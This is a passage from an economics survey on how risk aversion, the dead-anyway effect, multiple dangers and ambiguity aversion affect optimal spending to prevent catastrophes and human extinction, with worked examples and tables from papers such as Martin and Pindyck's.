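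Foncel and Treich also show that the fear of ruin rises with wealth, because richer people have more to lose and a dollar matters less to them. Richer societies should therefore spend more on preventing extinction. For losses of money, as Peter found, extra wealth can have the opposite effect. With $\gamma=2$ and death as bad as living on 10, the fear of ruin is 900 at a wealth of 100, ten times the ransom, and 3,800 at a wealth of 200.

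Survival is worth less to people if their income will be uncertain. Risk aversion then lowers the utility of surviving, and prudence raises the value of each dollar they keep. Both effects reduce the fear of ruin, so prudence can discourage spending to prevent extinction, but only when income is also at risk.

Economists have often assumed that more risk-averse people place a higher value on a statistical life, for example when they suggest that workers in dangerous jobs are less risk-averse than others. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Mortality Risk*, found this puzzling. Risk aversion is a dislike of more spread-out outcomes, but a person either lives or dies, and nothing can spread those two outcomes further apart. The formula for the value of a statistical life also doesn't contain the second derivative of utility, which economists use to measure risk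 aversion.

Risk aversion matters because it changes the value of a dollar relative to the value of staying alive. Suppose two people agree on the level of consumption that is as bad as death. The more risk-averse person's utility rises more steeply just above that level and more gently at high wealth, so a wealthy person who is more risk-averse loses less utility by giving up a dollar, relative to what they would lose by dying. If neither person cares about money after death, the more risk-averse one has the higher value of a statistical life.

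Eeckhoudt and Hammitt show that if two people disagree about how bad death is, a risk-averse person can have the same value of a statistical life as a risk-neutral person. For example, with a wealth of 100, a risk-neutral person who thinks death is as bad as living on 10 has the same value of a statistical life as a person with $\gamma=2$ who thinks it is as bad as living on 53. A survey that finds two groups equally willing to pay for safety therefore doesn't show that they are equally averse to financial risk.

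Eeckhoudt and Hammitt also conclude that when someone has no use for money after death, risk aversion has an ambiguous effect on willingness to pay for a partial reduction in risk. This conflicts with the certainty-equivalent result above, and their derivation is faulty. They take what a person would pay to eliminate the larger risk and subtract what the same person would pay to eliminate the smaller one. That difference isn't what the person would pay for a partial reduction, because they would still face the remaining risk after buying it.

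Suppose someone with a wealth of 100 regards death as being as bad as having nothing, and can pay to cut their risk of death from 90% to 80%. The cut doubles their chance of survival, so they would pay up to 50 if they were risk-neutral and up to 75 if they had square-root utility. Subtracting the certainty equivalent without the cut from the one with it wrongly gives 10 and 3.

Paying for safety leaves a person's heirs with less money if the person dies anyway, just as paying for prevention makes a money loss worse if it still happens. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt find that if people care about the money they leave to their heirs, and each extra dollar left is worth less than the one before, greater risk aversion can raise or lower the value of a statistical life, partly because prudence matters again. The published version, *Does risk aversion increase the value of mortality risk* (2004), concludes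 that the relationship is ambiguous under many plausible assumptions.

### The "dead-anyway" effect

The factor $1-p$ in the formula means that people pay more for the same cut in risk when they are more likely to die. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the *dead-anyway effect*. Someone who will probably die has little use for money and may rationally spend nearly all of it on a small chance of survival.

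A well-known puzzle about Russian roulette shows how having no use for money after a loss affects what people would pay to prevent it. Most people think that removing the only bullet from a six-chamber gun is worth more than removing one of four, although both lower the probability of death by 1/6. But removing one of four is worth more to someone who has no use for money after death. For example, a person with square-root utility and wealth of 100, for whom death is as bad as having nothing, would pay up to 31 to remove the only bullet and up to 56 to remove one of four.

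A *high-payment effect* works in the other direction when a few people bear a large risk and must pay to reduce it themselves. As they pay more, they become poorer and each further dollar matters more to them. Pratt and Zeckhauser suggest that a community near a toxic waste dump might pay \$1 million to avoid an expected one tenth of a death, but that a typical individual facing the whole one-in-ten risk would hardly spend that much.

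The dead-anyway effect makes people at high risk readily spend money that they don't expect to need, but a government spends money raised from everyone, including people who will almost certainly live. Pratt and Zeckhauser therefore argue that governments should remove the effect from willingness to pay before using it to set priorities. Extinction, however, threatens every taxpayer equally, so money loses as much value for those who pay as for those who benefit. If everyone is also equally wealthy, the correction changes nothing. In any case, the effect is small for unlikely dangers. A 2% risk raises the value of a statistical life by only about 2%, whereas a 50% risk doubles it.

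*The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (Breyer and Felder, 2002) points out that Pratt and Zeckhauser's explanation assumes that people cannot buy annuities or life insurance. With a fair annuity, a person gives up the wealth they would leave at death in exchange for more income if they live. Foncel and Treich describe a simple version, in which the members of a large group agree that survivors will share the wealth of those who die. Humanity as a whole cannot make such an arrangement for extinction, because there would be no survivors.

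### Giving up consumption before the catastrophe

The extinction result assumes that people feel the cost of prevention only if they survive. In practice, they often bear that cost before any extinction would occur, so they live less well in the meantime even if extinction follows.

We can see what changes by applying the preferences that Huber used for people who pay early. Let $\Delta=u_2(w_2)-u_D$ be the utility that extinction would take away tomorrow. Lifetime utility is $U_B=u_1(w_1-e)+u_D$ with extinction and $U_G=U_B+\Delta$ without it. As before, a person maximises the expected value of $\varphi(U)$, and a more concave $\varphi$ means greater risk aversion.

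Someone with $\varphi(U)=U$ spends until $-p'(e)\,\Delta=u_1'(w_1-e)$. For a more risk-averse person, scale the concave function $\varphi$ so that it leaves $U_B$ and $U_G$ unchanged at that level of spending. One more dollar then changes this person's expected utility by

$$u_1'(w_1-e)\,\big\{\,p\,[\,1-\varphi'(U_B)\,]+(1-p)\,[\,1-\varphi'(U_G)\,]\,\big\}.$$

Since $\varphi'(U_B)$ is above one and $\varphi'(U_G)$ is below one, the two terms have opposite signs again. The more risk-averse person spends more only if the probability of extinction is below

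$$\hat p=\frac{1-\varphi'(U_G)}{\varphi'(U_B)-\varphi'(U_G)}.$$

To see how low this threshold might be, take $\varphi(U)=-e^{-aU}$ and write $x=a\Delta$. The threshold becomes

$$\hat p=\frac1x-\frac1{e^x-1}.$$

A larger $x$ means greater risk aversion about whether there will be a future at all. The table illustrates $x$ with a choice between two options. One is a coin toss between extinction and a full future, and the other is a guaranteed future that adds less utility than the full one.

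| $x$ | Certain future worth as much as the coin toss | Probability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% of a full future | 34% |
| 4 | 17% | 23% |
| 10 | 7% | 10% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 2% |

If there is a 2% chance of extinction, greater caution lowers spending only for people who would trade a 50% chance of a full future for the certainty of one worth less than 1.4% as much. That is a very extreme attitude. The extinction result therefore holds fairly well for unlikely dangers even when people pay early, but at a risk of 20% or 30%, greater caution also lowers spending for people with much less extreme attitudes.

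The comparison is with someone whose $\varphi$ is a straight line, as in most work on the value of life. In *Risk Aversion and the Value of Risk to Life*, Bommier and Villeneuve (2008) note that this standard model, which goes back to Menahem Yaari in 1965, implicitly assumes that people are indifferent to risk about how long they live. Bommier and Villeneuve relax this assumption and estimate that current practice puts too little weight on reducing young people's risk of death.

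The threshold applies if society pays for prevention by cutting today's consumption. If society instead keeps today's consumption the same and invests less, prevention reduces tomorrow's consumption, a loss people bear only if they survive. The original proof then holds even for someone with a concave $\varphi$, and greater caution always raises spending on prevention.

When the danger is extinction, savings only make survival more attractive, so the option to save widens the gap between survival and extinction instead of narrowing it.

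The person with $\gamma=4$ in the earlier example has an income of 100 today and 100 tomorrow and faces a 2% chance of losing 90 tomorrow. To halve that chance, they would pay 55 today if they could not save, but only about 5 if they could. If the loss is instead death, judged as bad as living on 10, they would still pay 55 if they could not save or borrow. If they could do both without interest, they would pay about 90, because they could spread the payment over both periods and would have no reason to save for the bad outcome. Humanity cannot borrow from anyone else, but it can shift part of the cost to the future by investing less.

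### Catastrophes that leave survivors

If a catastrophe leaves survivors who need resources, money spent on prevention is money they no longer have. Suppose that a share $\sigma$ of possible catastrophes would leave survivors with $B$ each and the rest would kill everyone. For simplicity, suppose also that people regard extinction as being exactly as bad as living on $B$. If a more risk-averse society spends as much as a less risk-averse one, another dollar changes its expected utility by

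$$p\,\sigma\,u'(B)\,[\,1-k'(u(B))\,]+(1-p)\,u'(G)\,[\,1-k'(u(G))\,].$$

With $\sigma=0$, only the positive term remains, as in the extinction proof. With $\sigma=1$, the expression reduces to the original one for a loss of money, and the ambiguity returns in full. For values in between, the result depends on how $p\sigma$, the probability of a catastrophe that leaves survivors, compares with $1-p$, the probability of no catastrophe.

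For example, suppose a society with $\gamma=2$ chooses a level of prevention that leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe. Its wealth is 100 if catastrophe is avoided, and any survivors of a catastrophe have 10. If every catastrophe left survivors, a society with $\gamma=4$ would spend less than the first society, because 2% is above the threshold of about 0.6%. If fewer than about 28% of catastrophes left survivors, the society with $\gamma=4$ would spend more. A small chance of survivors therefore doesn't overturn the extinction result here, although it would for a more cautious society or one whose survivors would be poorer.

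How badly survivors would need the money depends on what is left as well as on how many people die. A pandemic that killed most people but left farms, buildings and machines intact might leave more resources per survivor than there were before. A nuclear war that killed the same number could leave the survivors without food. Prevention spending that reduced food reserves would harm survivors of the war far more than survivors of the pandemic.

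## How other dangers change the value of preventing one catastrophe

The models so far include only one danger, but people and governments face many. Another danger to people's wealth usually makes preventing a catastrophe more valuable, because they may already be poor when it comes, whereas another danger to their survival usually makes prevention less valuable, because they may not live to benefit from it.

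### A second possible loss

Courbage, Loubergé and Peter (2017), in *Optimal Prevention for Multiple Risks*, extended Menegatti's two-period model, in which people pay today to lower the probability of a loss tomorrow and cannot save. Besides the preventable loss $\ell$, a person may now suffer a second loss $g$ that they can do nothing about. Let $r$ be the probability that the second loss occurs if the first one does. The best level of prevention satisfies

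$$-p'(e)\,[\,(1-r)\,\alpha+r\,\beta\,]=u'(w_1-e),$$

where $\alpha=u(w_2)-u(w_2-\ell)$ is the harm from the first loss to someone who has escaped the second, and $\beta=u(w_2-g)-u(w_2-g-\ell)$ is the harm to someone who has not. For anyone who is risk-averse, $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, because losing the same amount hurts more when one is poorer. The second danger therefore raises the benefit of prevention. It leaves the cost unchanged, because people pay today, before either loss can occur. They spend more as a result.

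The possibility of a second loss makes preventing the first more valuable even if the two are negatively correlated, unless they can never occur together. Negative correlation reduces the increase in value by making $r$ smaller. Suppose someone with logarithmic utility will have 100 tomorrow and might lose 40 in each of two ways. The first loss reduces utility by about 2.2 times as much if the second has also occurred. If the second has an independent 10% chance of occurring, it raises the benefit of preventing the first by about 11%. If negative correlation cuts $r$ to 5%, the benefit still rises by about 6%.

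By contrast, a person may want less insurance when a second risk is negatively correlated with the first, because the two partly cancel out. The 2017 model's result for prevention requires risk aversion but not prudence, because its second risk can only make people poorer. But Louis Eeckhoudt and co-authors found in 2012 that an independent second risk that is as likely to help as to hurt, with an average of zero, raises prevention only if people are prudent.

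If people pay for prevention in the same period as the losses, a second danger also raises the utility cost of prevention, because they may need the money after suffering both losses. Suppose someone with $\gamma=4$ and wealth of 100 faces a 2% chance of a preventable loss after their current spending, and an independent 10% chance of a second loss is added. If each loss is 40, the benefit of the last dollar of prevention rises about fourfold and its cost rises less than threefold, so the person spends more. If the preventable loss is 50 and the other is 45, the benefit rises by a factor of about 115 but the cost rises by a factor of about 248, so the person spends less. As with a single danger, the intuitive answer fails when the worst outcome is close to ruin.

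Courbage, Loubergé and Peter find that when people can prevent both losses, the two kinds of prevention are substitutes. Spending on one leaves less money for the other and also makes the other loss less likely to strike someone who is already poor. If a government forces people to guard against fire, they may therefore take less care to prevent burglary.

### Extinction risk as a source of impatience

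A danger to survival affects how much people care about the future at all. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, compare two such dangers, a probability $m$ of dying in each period and a probability $M$ that humanity goes extinct. A selfish person treats them alike, because either one would end their consumption. Someone who cares equally about their descendants does not. If births replace deaths, the family goes on consuming after any one member dies, and expected utility is

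$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(1-M)^t\,u(c_t).$$

The extinction risk acts as a discount rate but the individual death rate does not, because people can have children as a hedge against their own deaths, but not against extinction.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe in a higher extinction risk become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing extinction. This lower investment could then raise the risk further. They offer this as one reason societies spend too little on climate change, pandemics and the risks of advanced AI. They make an exception for measures that people believe would lower the risk.

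This exception is broad, since the purpose of prevention is to lower the risk. In their model, $M$ is fixed and nobody can pay to change it, so the model alone doesn't establish how a higher $M$ affects the value of reducing $M$.

### Persistent and one-off dangers

To find out, suppose that utility is a constant $u$ in every year that humanity survives, and zero after extinction. If the annual risk stays at $M$ forever, the future is worth

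$$V=u+(1-M)\,u+(1-M)^2u+\dots=\frac{u}{M}.$$

If annual utility is $u$ and the annual risk is $M$, the expected future is worth about $u/M$, which is 100 years' worth of utility at a risk of 1% and 50 at 2%. A small permanent cut of $\Delta$ in the annual risk adds about $u\Delta/M^2$, and a permanent cut by a small fraction $x$ of the existing risk adds about $ux/M$. If the cut lasts only one year, the gains are $u\Delta/M$ and $ux$.

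| Reduction in risk | Gain at $M=1\%$ | Gain at $M=2\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points, permanently | 11.1 years | 2.6 years |
| One tenth of the risk, permanently | 11.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 0.1 percentage points, for one year | 0.10 years | 0.05 years |
| One tenth of the risk, for one year | 0.10 years | 0.10 years |

Growiec and Prettner are largely right about a persistent danger. Doubling the risk divides the value of a small permanent cut by about four if the cut is a fixed number of percentage points, and by two if it is a fixed proportion of the risk. People whom prevention saves from extinction this year still face the same danger next year, so the larger the danger, the less time they gain.

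The paradox weakens if people also discount the future for reasons other than the danger, at a rate $\delta$. The future is then worth about $u/(M+\delta)$. A proportional cut in $M$ becomes more valuable as $M$ rises to $\delta$, and less valuable as $M$ rises further. Removing the danger completely is always worth more when the danger is larger. With $\delta=1\%$, it adds 50 years' worth of utility if $M$ is 1% and about 67 if $M$ is 2%.

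Second, the table gives the benefit of prevention but not its cost. If people pay once at the start, the cost doesn't depend on $M$. But if they must give up some consumption every year to keep the risk down, they pay only while they survive, so a higher risk shortens the time they expect to pay. With no other discounting, the most they would give up each year to cut the risk permanently by one tenth is the amount of consumption that lowers annual utility by one tenth, whether $M$ is 1% or 2%.

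The paradox disappears for a danger that arises only once. If humanity faces a single probability $p$ of extinction and a future worth $V$ if it survives, its prospects are worth $(1-p)V$. Lowering $p$ by one percentage point adds $0.01V$, whether $p$ falls from 2% to 1% or from 50% to 49%. Lowering $p$ by a tenth of its value adds $0.1\,pV$, which increases with $p$. People would even pay more for a one-point cut when $p$ is higher, because of the dead-anyway effect. A higher estimate of a one-off danger is therefore no reason to care less about preventing it. A single transition to very capable AI might be a danger of this kind, whereas a risk that returned with every new system would be persistent.

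Even for a one-off danger, $V$ depends on what dangers come afterwards. If the later annual risk of extinction is 1%, cutting the one-off danger by one percentage point adds a year's worth of utility, but if the later risk is 2%, the same cut adds only half a year's worth. Each persistent danger also makes preventing the others less valuable. Removing an annual danger of 1% adds 50 years if another danger of 1% remains, but only 5 years if the remaining danger is 4%.

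The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar case in *High risk, low reward*. He concludes that, across a range of assumptions, high existential risk greatly reduces the value of lowering it. The main way to resist this conclusion is to suppose that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level, which Thorstad doubts. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, an online reply, objects that his conclusion holds only if the chance of reaching near-zero risk is itself close to zero.

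The arithmetic supports the reply. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the later annual risk will be 1% and a 5% chance that it will be 0.01%. The future is then worth 595 years on average, compared with 100 if the risk were certain to be 1%, and 500 of those years come from the unlikely safe case. But the safe case matters this much only to people who give distant generations nearly full weight. For someone who discounts utility by 1% a year for other reasons, the same 5% chance raises the value of the future only from about 50 years to 52.

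One-off dangers have less effect on the value of preventing each other. Humanity has to survive all of them, so if they are independent, its chance of survival is the product of the separate chances. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) point out that the same absolute improvement is therefore worth most against the danger that humanity is least likely to survive. If the chances of surviving two dangers are 4% and 40%, raising the first to 9% does more good than raising the second to 80%, because the overall chance of survival becomes 3.6% rather than 3.2%. This makes little difference when the risks are low. A second one-off danger with a 2% risk lowers the value of preventing the first by only 2%.

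It may not lower optimal spending at all. If people feel the cost of prevention only if they survive, and a separate danger has probability $p_2$, they maximise

$$(1-p(e))\,(1-p_2)\,u(w-e).$$

The factor $1-p_2$ multiplies the whole objective, so it does not affect the best choice of $e$. The other danger makes survival less likely, which reduces the benefit of prevention and the value of keeping the money by the same proportion. If people instead give up consumption before either danger arises, the other danger reduces the benefit of prevention but not its cost, so they spend less.

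### Which catastrophes to avert

Martin and Pindyck (2015) prove in *Averting Catastrophes* that a government facing several catastrophes can do too much prevention if it judges each project separately and goes ahead whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. This can happen when the projects are large or numerous. In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to occur later, and each would halve consumption. Society has $\gamma=2$ and can avert either one by giving up 35% of its consumption both now and later. It would pay up to 40% to avert one, so each project seems worthwhile on its own. But once society has averted one, it would pay only 33% to avert the other, which is less than the cost, so it is best to avert exactly one.

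This is because each catastrophe is worse for a society that also suffers the other, so averting one makes the other less harmful. Courbage, Loubergé and Peter describe the same mechanism working in reverse.

The general model has many types of catastrophe. Each type strikes at random at a constant average rate, and each time it strikes, it permanently reduces consumption by some percentage. Let $m_i$ be the largest share of consumption that society would give up forever to avert type $i$ while the others remain, and $\tau_i$ the share that it would actually have to give up. For $\gamma>1$, define the benefit and cost in terms of utility as

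$$B_i=(1-m_i)^{1-\gamma}-1,\qquad K_i=(1-\tau_i)^{1-\gamma}-1.$$

Society should then avert the set $S$ of catastrophes for which

$$\frac{1+\sum_{i\in S}B_i}{\prod_{i\in S}(1+K_i)}$$

is largest. Martin and Pindyck summarise the rule as "benefits add, costs multiply".

To see where it comes from, note that total welfare in the model equals $1/[(1-\gamma)D]$, where $D$ is the rate at which society discounts future utility after allowing for growth and catastrophes. Each type of catastrophe lowers $D$ by a fixed amount, so the gains in $D$ from averting several types add up. Each cost takes a share of the consumption that is left after the others, so costs multiply. A society that has already decided to avert catastrophe 1 should avert catastrophe 2 as well only if

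$$\frac{B_2}{K_2}>1+B_1.$$

The more valuable it is to avert the first catastrophe, the higher the hurdle for averting the second. The cost of averting the first doesn't affect this hurdle, because with power utility the share of consumption that people would give up does not depend on how much they consume.

Choosing the best project first and then adding the next best can miss the best combination. Martin and Pindyck give an example with $\gamma=2$, in which averting catastrophe A is worth half of consumption and costs a third, while averting B or C alone is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. If society could avert only one, it should choose A. It would then add B and stop, for a score of 1.39 on the rule above. Averting B and C but not A scores 1.41. In general, society has to compare every possible combination.

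Relative risk aversion determines how strongly the projects interact. A second catastrophe reduces consumption, so the first would destroy less in absolute terms, but each unit it destroyed would matter more. With logarithmic utility ($\gamma=1$) these effects cancel, and society can judge each project separately. If $\gamma$ is above 1, the greater value of each unit outweighs the smaller loss. In the model of Courbage, Loubergé and Peter, the losses are fixed amounts instead of percentages, so any degree of risk aversion makes the projects interact.

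The value of averting a small catastrophe also depends on the others if there are enough of them. If averting each one on its own is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should avert only 17 of them when risk aversion is $\gamma=2$, and only 6 when $\gamma=4$. If $\gamma$ is high enough, society should avert exactly one, however many would be worth averting on their own. Greater risk aversion can therefore reduce the number of catastrophes worth averting even as it raises what society would pay to avert each.

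Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven catastrophes, using rough estimates and converting deaths into equivalent losses of consumption.

| | Average number per year | Average loss | Cost of averting | Worth at $\gamma=2$ | Worth at $\gamma=4$ | Avert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very deadly virus | 0.02 | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 6% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% | Yes |
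| Floods | 0.17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 0.14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% | Only at $\gamma=2$ |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% | Only at $\gamma=2$ |
| Climate catastrophe | 0.004 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% | Only at $\gamma=4$ |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% | No |

Every project passes the separate test at both values of $\gamma$, but society should not carry out all seven at either value. The climate catastrophe is rare and severe, so its importance grows rapidly with risk aversion, and at $\gamma=4$ the climate project displaces the storm project. Bioterrorism would drop out at $\gamma=4$ even without the climate project, because averting the virus alone raises the hurdle too high for it. The estimates for terrorism, pandemics and climate are speculative, and storms miss the hurdle at $\gamma=4$ by only about 2%, so the table is more reliable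 as evidence that the projects interact than as a guide to which ones to choose. If both costs and benefits changed the growth rate of consumption instead of its level, the projects would not interact in this way, and society could judge each one separately.

The rule also covers partial prevention. Halving a catastrophe's frequency gives half the benefit $B_i$ of eliminating it. Because $m_i$ rises less than proportionally with $B_i$, society would pay more than half as much to halve the frequency as to eliminate the catastrophe.

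*Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) treats deaths directly. It considers pandemics that arrive once every 50 years on average, kill about 4% of the population and leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. With $\gamma=3$ and a value of a statistical life of seven times lifetime consumption, society would give up about 10% of consumption forever to avert them. About 40% of that willingness to pay exists only because society also faces severe recessions. Because deaths divide people into two groups with different levels of welfare, the 2015 rule no longer applies, and one has to calculate welfare separately for each combination of projects.

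Neither paper includes a danger that could end society. Adding an annual extinction risk of $M$ that nobody can change to the 2015 model raises the discount rate $D$ by $M$. With $\gamma=2$ and an extinction risk of 1% a year, the share of consumption that society would pay to avert the deadly virus falls from 15.9% to 12.1%. For the climate catastrophe, it falls from 4.8% to 3.5%, which is less than the 4% that averting it would cost.

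## Uncertain probabilities and prevention that may not work

The earlier models assume that people know how likely a loss is and how much their spending will lower that probability, but they often know neither when the danger is new. Someone who maximises expected utility can average the probabilities they consider possible and use the average in the earlier formulas, but many people don't behave this way. They prefer a bet that wins with probability 1/2 to one whose probability of winning is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4, although the average chance of winning is the same. Economists call this dislike of unknown probabilities *ambiguity aversion*.

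### Ambiguity aversion with two scenarios

Most work on prevention under ambiguity uses the *smooth model*, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005. A person considers several scenarios, each with its own probability of loss, and gives each a weight. They maximise the weighted average of $\psi(U)$, where $U$ is their expected utility in a scenario and $\psi$ is an increasing function. If $\psi$ is a straight line, only the average probability matters, and the person is ambiguity-neutral. If $\psi$ is concave, the person dislikes differences in expected utility between scenarios, just as someone with a concave utility function $u$ dislikes differences between levels of wealth.

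The person with $\gamma=2$ and a wealth of 100 might lose 90. Half of the experts now put the chance of loss at 1% and the other half at 3%. If we scale utility to be 1 at a wealth of 100 and 0 at a wealth of 10, expected utility is 0.99 in the optimistic scenario and 0.97 in the pessimistic one. Suppose $\psi$ is three times as steep at 0.97 as at 0.99. A small improvement in the pessimistic scenario then counts three times as much as the same improvement in the optimistic one. When weighing small changes, this person acts as if the chance of loss were ¾ × 3% + ¼ × 1% = 2.5%, instead of the average of 2%.

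An ambiguity-averse person always values damage limitation more than an ambiguity-neutral person does, because a smaller loss makes it matter less which experts are right about its probability. The ambiguity-averse person would pay 15.0 to halve the loss, while the ambiguity-neutral person would pay 13.4. Economists reached conflicting answers about prevention. Snow found in *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection* (2011) that ambiguity aversion raises spending. Alary, Gollier and Treich gave conditions under which it lowers spending in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection* (2013).

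The table shows how both can be right. Each measure lowers the average chance of loss from 2% to 1%, but they have different effects in the two scenarios. The last two columns show the most each person would pay if $\psi$ is exponential.

| Chance of loss after the measure (1% or 3% before) | Ambiguity-neutral | Ambiguity-averse |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 2% | 3.51 | 2.80 |
| 0.5% or 1.5% | 3.51 | 3.71 |
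| 1% in both scenarios | 3.51 | 4.14 |

The ambiguity-averse person pays less for the first measure, which leaves the experts' estimates as far apart as before, and more for the other two, which also bring the estimates closer together.

To see why, let $d(e)$ be the gap between the pessimistic and the optimistic probability when the person spends $e$. The last dollar of prevention raises expected utility by more in the pessimistic scenario than in the optimistic one if

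$$-d'(e)\,[\,u(G)-u(B)\,]-d(e)\,[\,u'(B)-u'(G)\,]>0.$$

An ambiguity-averse person gives the pessimistic scenario extra weight, so they spend more than an ambiguity-neutral person if this inequality holds and less if it is reversed. If spending leaves the gap unchanged, $d'$ is zero and only the negative term remains. This term arises because a person can pay for prevention and still suffer the loss, which is more likely in the pessimistic scenario. Alary and colleagues studied cases in which spending leaves the gap unchanged or widens it.

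Snow assumed that spending lowers the probability of loss by the same percentage in every scenario. The probability is then $\theta\,p(e)$, where $\theta$ differs between scenarios and averages one. At the ambiguity-neutral person's best level of spending, marginal benefit minus marginal cost equals $(\theta-1)\,u'(G)$ in each scenario, which averages zero. This difference is positive in the pessimistic scenario, so an ambiguity-averse person spends more.

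Narrowing the gap is not always enough, because rearranging the inequality gives

$$-\frac{d'(e)}{d(e)}>\frac{u'(B)-u'(G)}{u(G)-u(B)}.$$

The last unit of money spent must narrow the gap by at least the percentage on the right side, which depends on risk aversion. For someone with $\gamma=2$ who will have either 100 or 10, that minimum is 11%. If they will have either 100 or 80, it is about 2%. Richard Peter and Pascal Toquebeuf derived a similar condition in 2020 from a different model of ambiguity.

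Whether spending on prevention narrows the gap between experts' estimates of the risk depends on what they disagree about. A lock that stops half of all burglars halves the risk whether burglars are common or rare, so it also halves the gap, as in Snow's model. If spending removes one well-understood cause of loss and the experts disagree about the other causes, the gap stays the same. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Risk Management Choices* (2015) reports an experiment in which people spent more on precaution when they knew the probability of loss than when it was ambiguous.

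The negative term becomes positive if nobody would need money after the loss, because people then bear the cost of prevention only if they survive, which is less likely in the pessimistic scenario. Ambiguity aversion therefore raises spending to prevent extinction whenever that spending doesn't widen the gap. If the gap stays the same, the increase is small for unlikely dangers. When extinction is as bad as living on 10, the person in the example would pay 8.37 to lower both probabilities by one percentage point, and an ambiguity-neutral person would pay 8.33.

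### Ambiguity when people pay early

Berger (2014) extended the analysis to people who pay today to prevent a loss tomorrow. What they give up today is the same in every scenario, so ambiguity affects only the benefit of prevention. If spending lowers the probability of loss by the same amount in every scenario, the benefit is also the same, and ambiguity aversion alone no longer lowers spending.

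The result then depends on *ambiguity prudence*, which in this model means that people become less averse to ambiguity as their prospects improve. Lowering the probability of loss has an additional benefit for ambiguity-prudent people, because they then mind the remaining ambiguity less. They spend more than ambiguity-neutral people if prevention narrows the gap or leaves it unchanged. People whose ambiguity aversion is constant spend more only if prevention narrows the gap.

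The person in the example has constant ambiguity aversion. If they had 100 today and could not save, they would pay 8.26 of it to lower both probabilities by one percentage point, the same amount as someone who is ambiguity-neutral. They would pay 9.70 to halve both probabilities.

Berger's model doesn't include saving. If people can save, the one-period condition applies again, so ambiguity can raise the cost of prevention as well as its benefit, as in Alary and colleagues' work.

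Ambiguity prudence also matters for the value of a statistical life. Bleichrodt, Courbage and Rey find that ambiguity aversion alone does not necessarily make people willing to pay more for safety when their risk of death seems more ambiguous.

### Disagreement about a climate catastrophe

*Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion* (Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni, 2017) applies this theory to a possible collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry heat northwards. It uses a survey by Kirsten Zickfeld and co-authors, who asked 12 climate scientists how likely a collapse was at different levels of warming. Four scientists put the probability at 5% or more for 2°C of warming by 2100, and two put it at 90% for 6°C. Three put it at zero for every level of warming.

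The scientists thus disagreed less about a cooler future than about a hotter one, so cutting emissions narrows the gap between their estimates and lowers the average risk. This is partly because the curves that Berger and colleagues fitted to the answers all assume zero risk without warming, which is reasonable for a danger that warming causes.

They then added the possible collapse to DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate, assuming that it would permanently destroy 20% of output. They measured aversion to disagreement among the experts with a parameter $\mu$, on the same scale as relative risk aversion $\gamma$. A decision-maker is ambiguity-neutral if $\mu=\gamma$ and ambiguity-averse if $\mu$ is larger. The social cost of carbon in the table is the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide in 2015.

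| | Extra cut in emissions, 2010–2100 | Social cost of carbon (dollars) | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No possible collapse | – | 17.7 | 3.1°C |
| $\gamma=0$, $\mu=0$ | 13.4% | 20.4 | 2.91°C |
| $\gamma=1$, $\mu=1$ | 15.3% | 20.8 | 2.89°C |
| $\gamma=1$, $\mu=10$ | 18.8% | 21.5 | 2.84°C |
| $\gamma=10$, $\mu=10$ | 42.4% | 27.0 | 2.50°C |

Ambiguity aversion raises the cut in emissions from 15.3% to 18.8% when $\gamma=1$. The increase is modest compared with the 13.4% cut that even a decision-maker with no aversion to risk or ambiguity would choose because of the possible collapse. Nearly all of the increase comes from the narrowing of the gap between the scientists' answers. When Berger and colleagues replaced those answers with artificial ones differing by the same amount at every level of warming, ambiguity prudence had almost no effect. The results also depend on the assumed damage,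 which they call "rather speculative". With $\gamma=4$, raising $\mu$ from 0 to 10 adds 1.3 percentage points to the cut in emissions if a collapse would destroy 10% of output, and 19.8 points if it would destroy 30%.

Economists disagree about whether a government should be ambiguity-averse. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that expected utility is the dominant guide to how one should decide, but they see nothing irrational in departing from it when nobody knows the probabilities. A critic could reply that all three measures in the earlier two-scenario table leave the same average chance of loss, so someone who pays 4.14 for one and 2.80 for another is paying more for agreement among experts and getting no additional safety. This objection is stronger when there are good grounds for the weights used in the average. The weights here may be arbitrary, because Berger and colleagues weighted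 the scientists equally only because they had no information about who was more reliable.

### Measures that might not work

People may also know how likely a loss is but not how well a protective measure will work. Li and Peter's 2018 working paper *Should We Do More When We Know Less?*, published as a journal article in 2021, studies this problem for people who maximise expected utility. Its results are therefore relevant to what people should do, even if they reject ambiguity aversion.

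Expected utility depends only on the average probability of loss, so uncertainty about how well prevention works changes neither willingness to pay nor optimal spending, as long as its average effect stays the same. The person with $\gamma=2$, who would pay 3.51 to halve a 2% chance of losing 90, would pay the same for a measure that is equally likely to remove the danger or do nothing. Doubts about whether AI safety research works reduce its value to such a person only if they reduce its expected effect. The ambiguity-averse person from the earlier example would pay 2.21 for the unreliable measure, because buying it replaces a known 2% chance of loss with one that could be either 0% or 2%.

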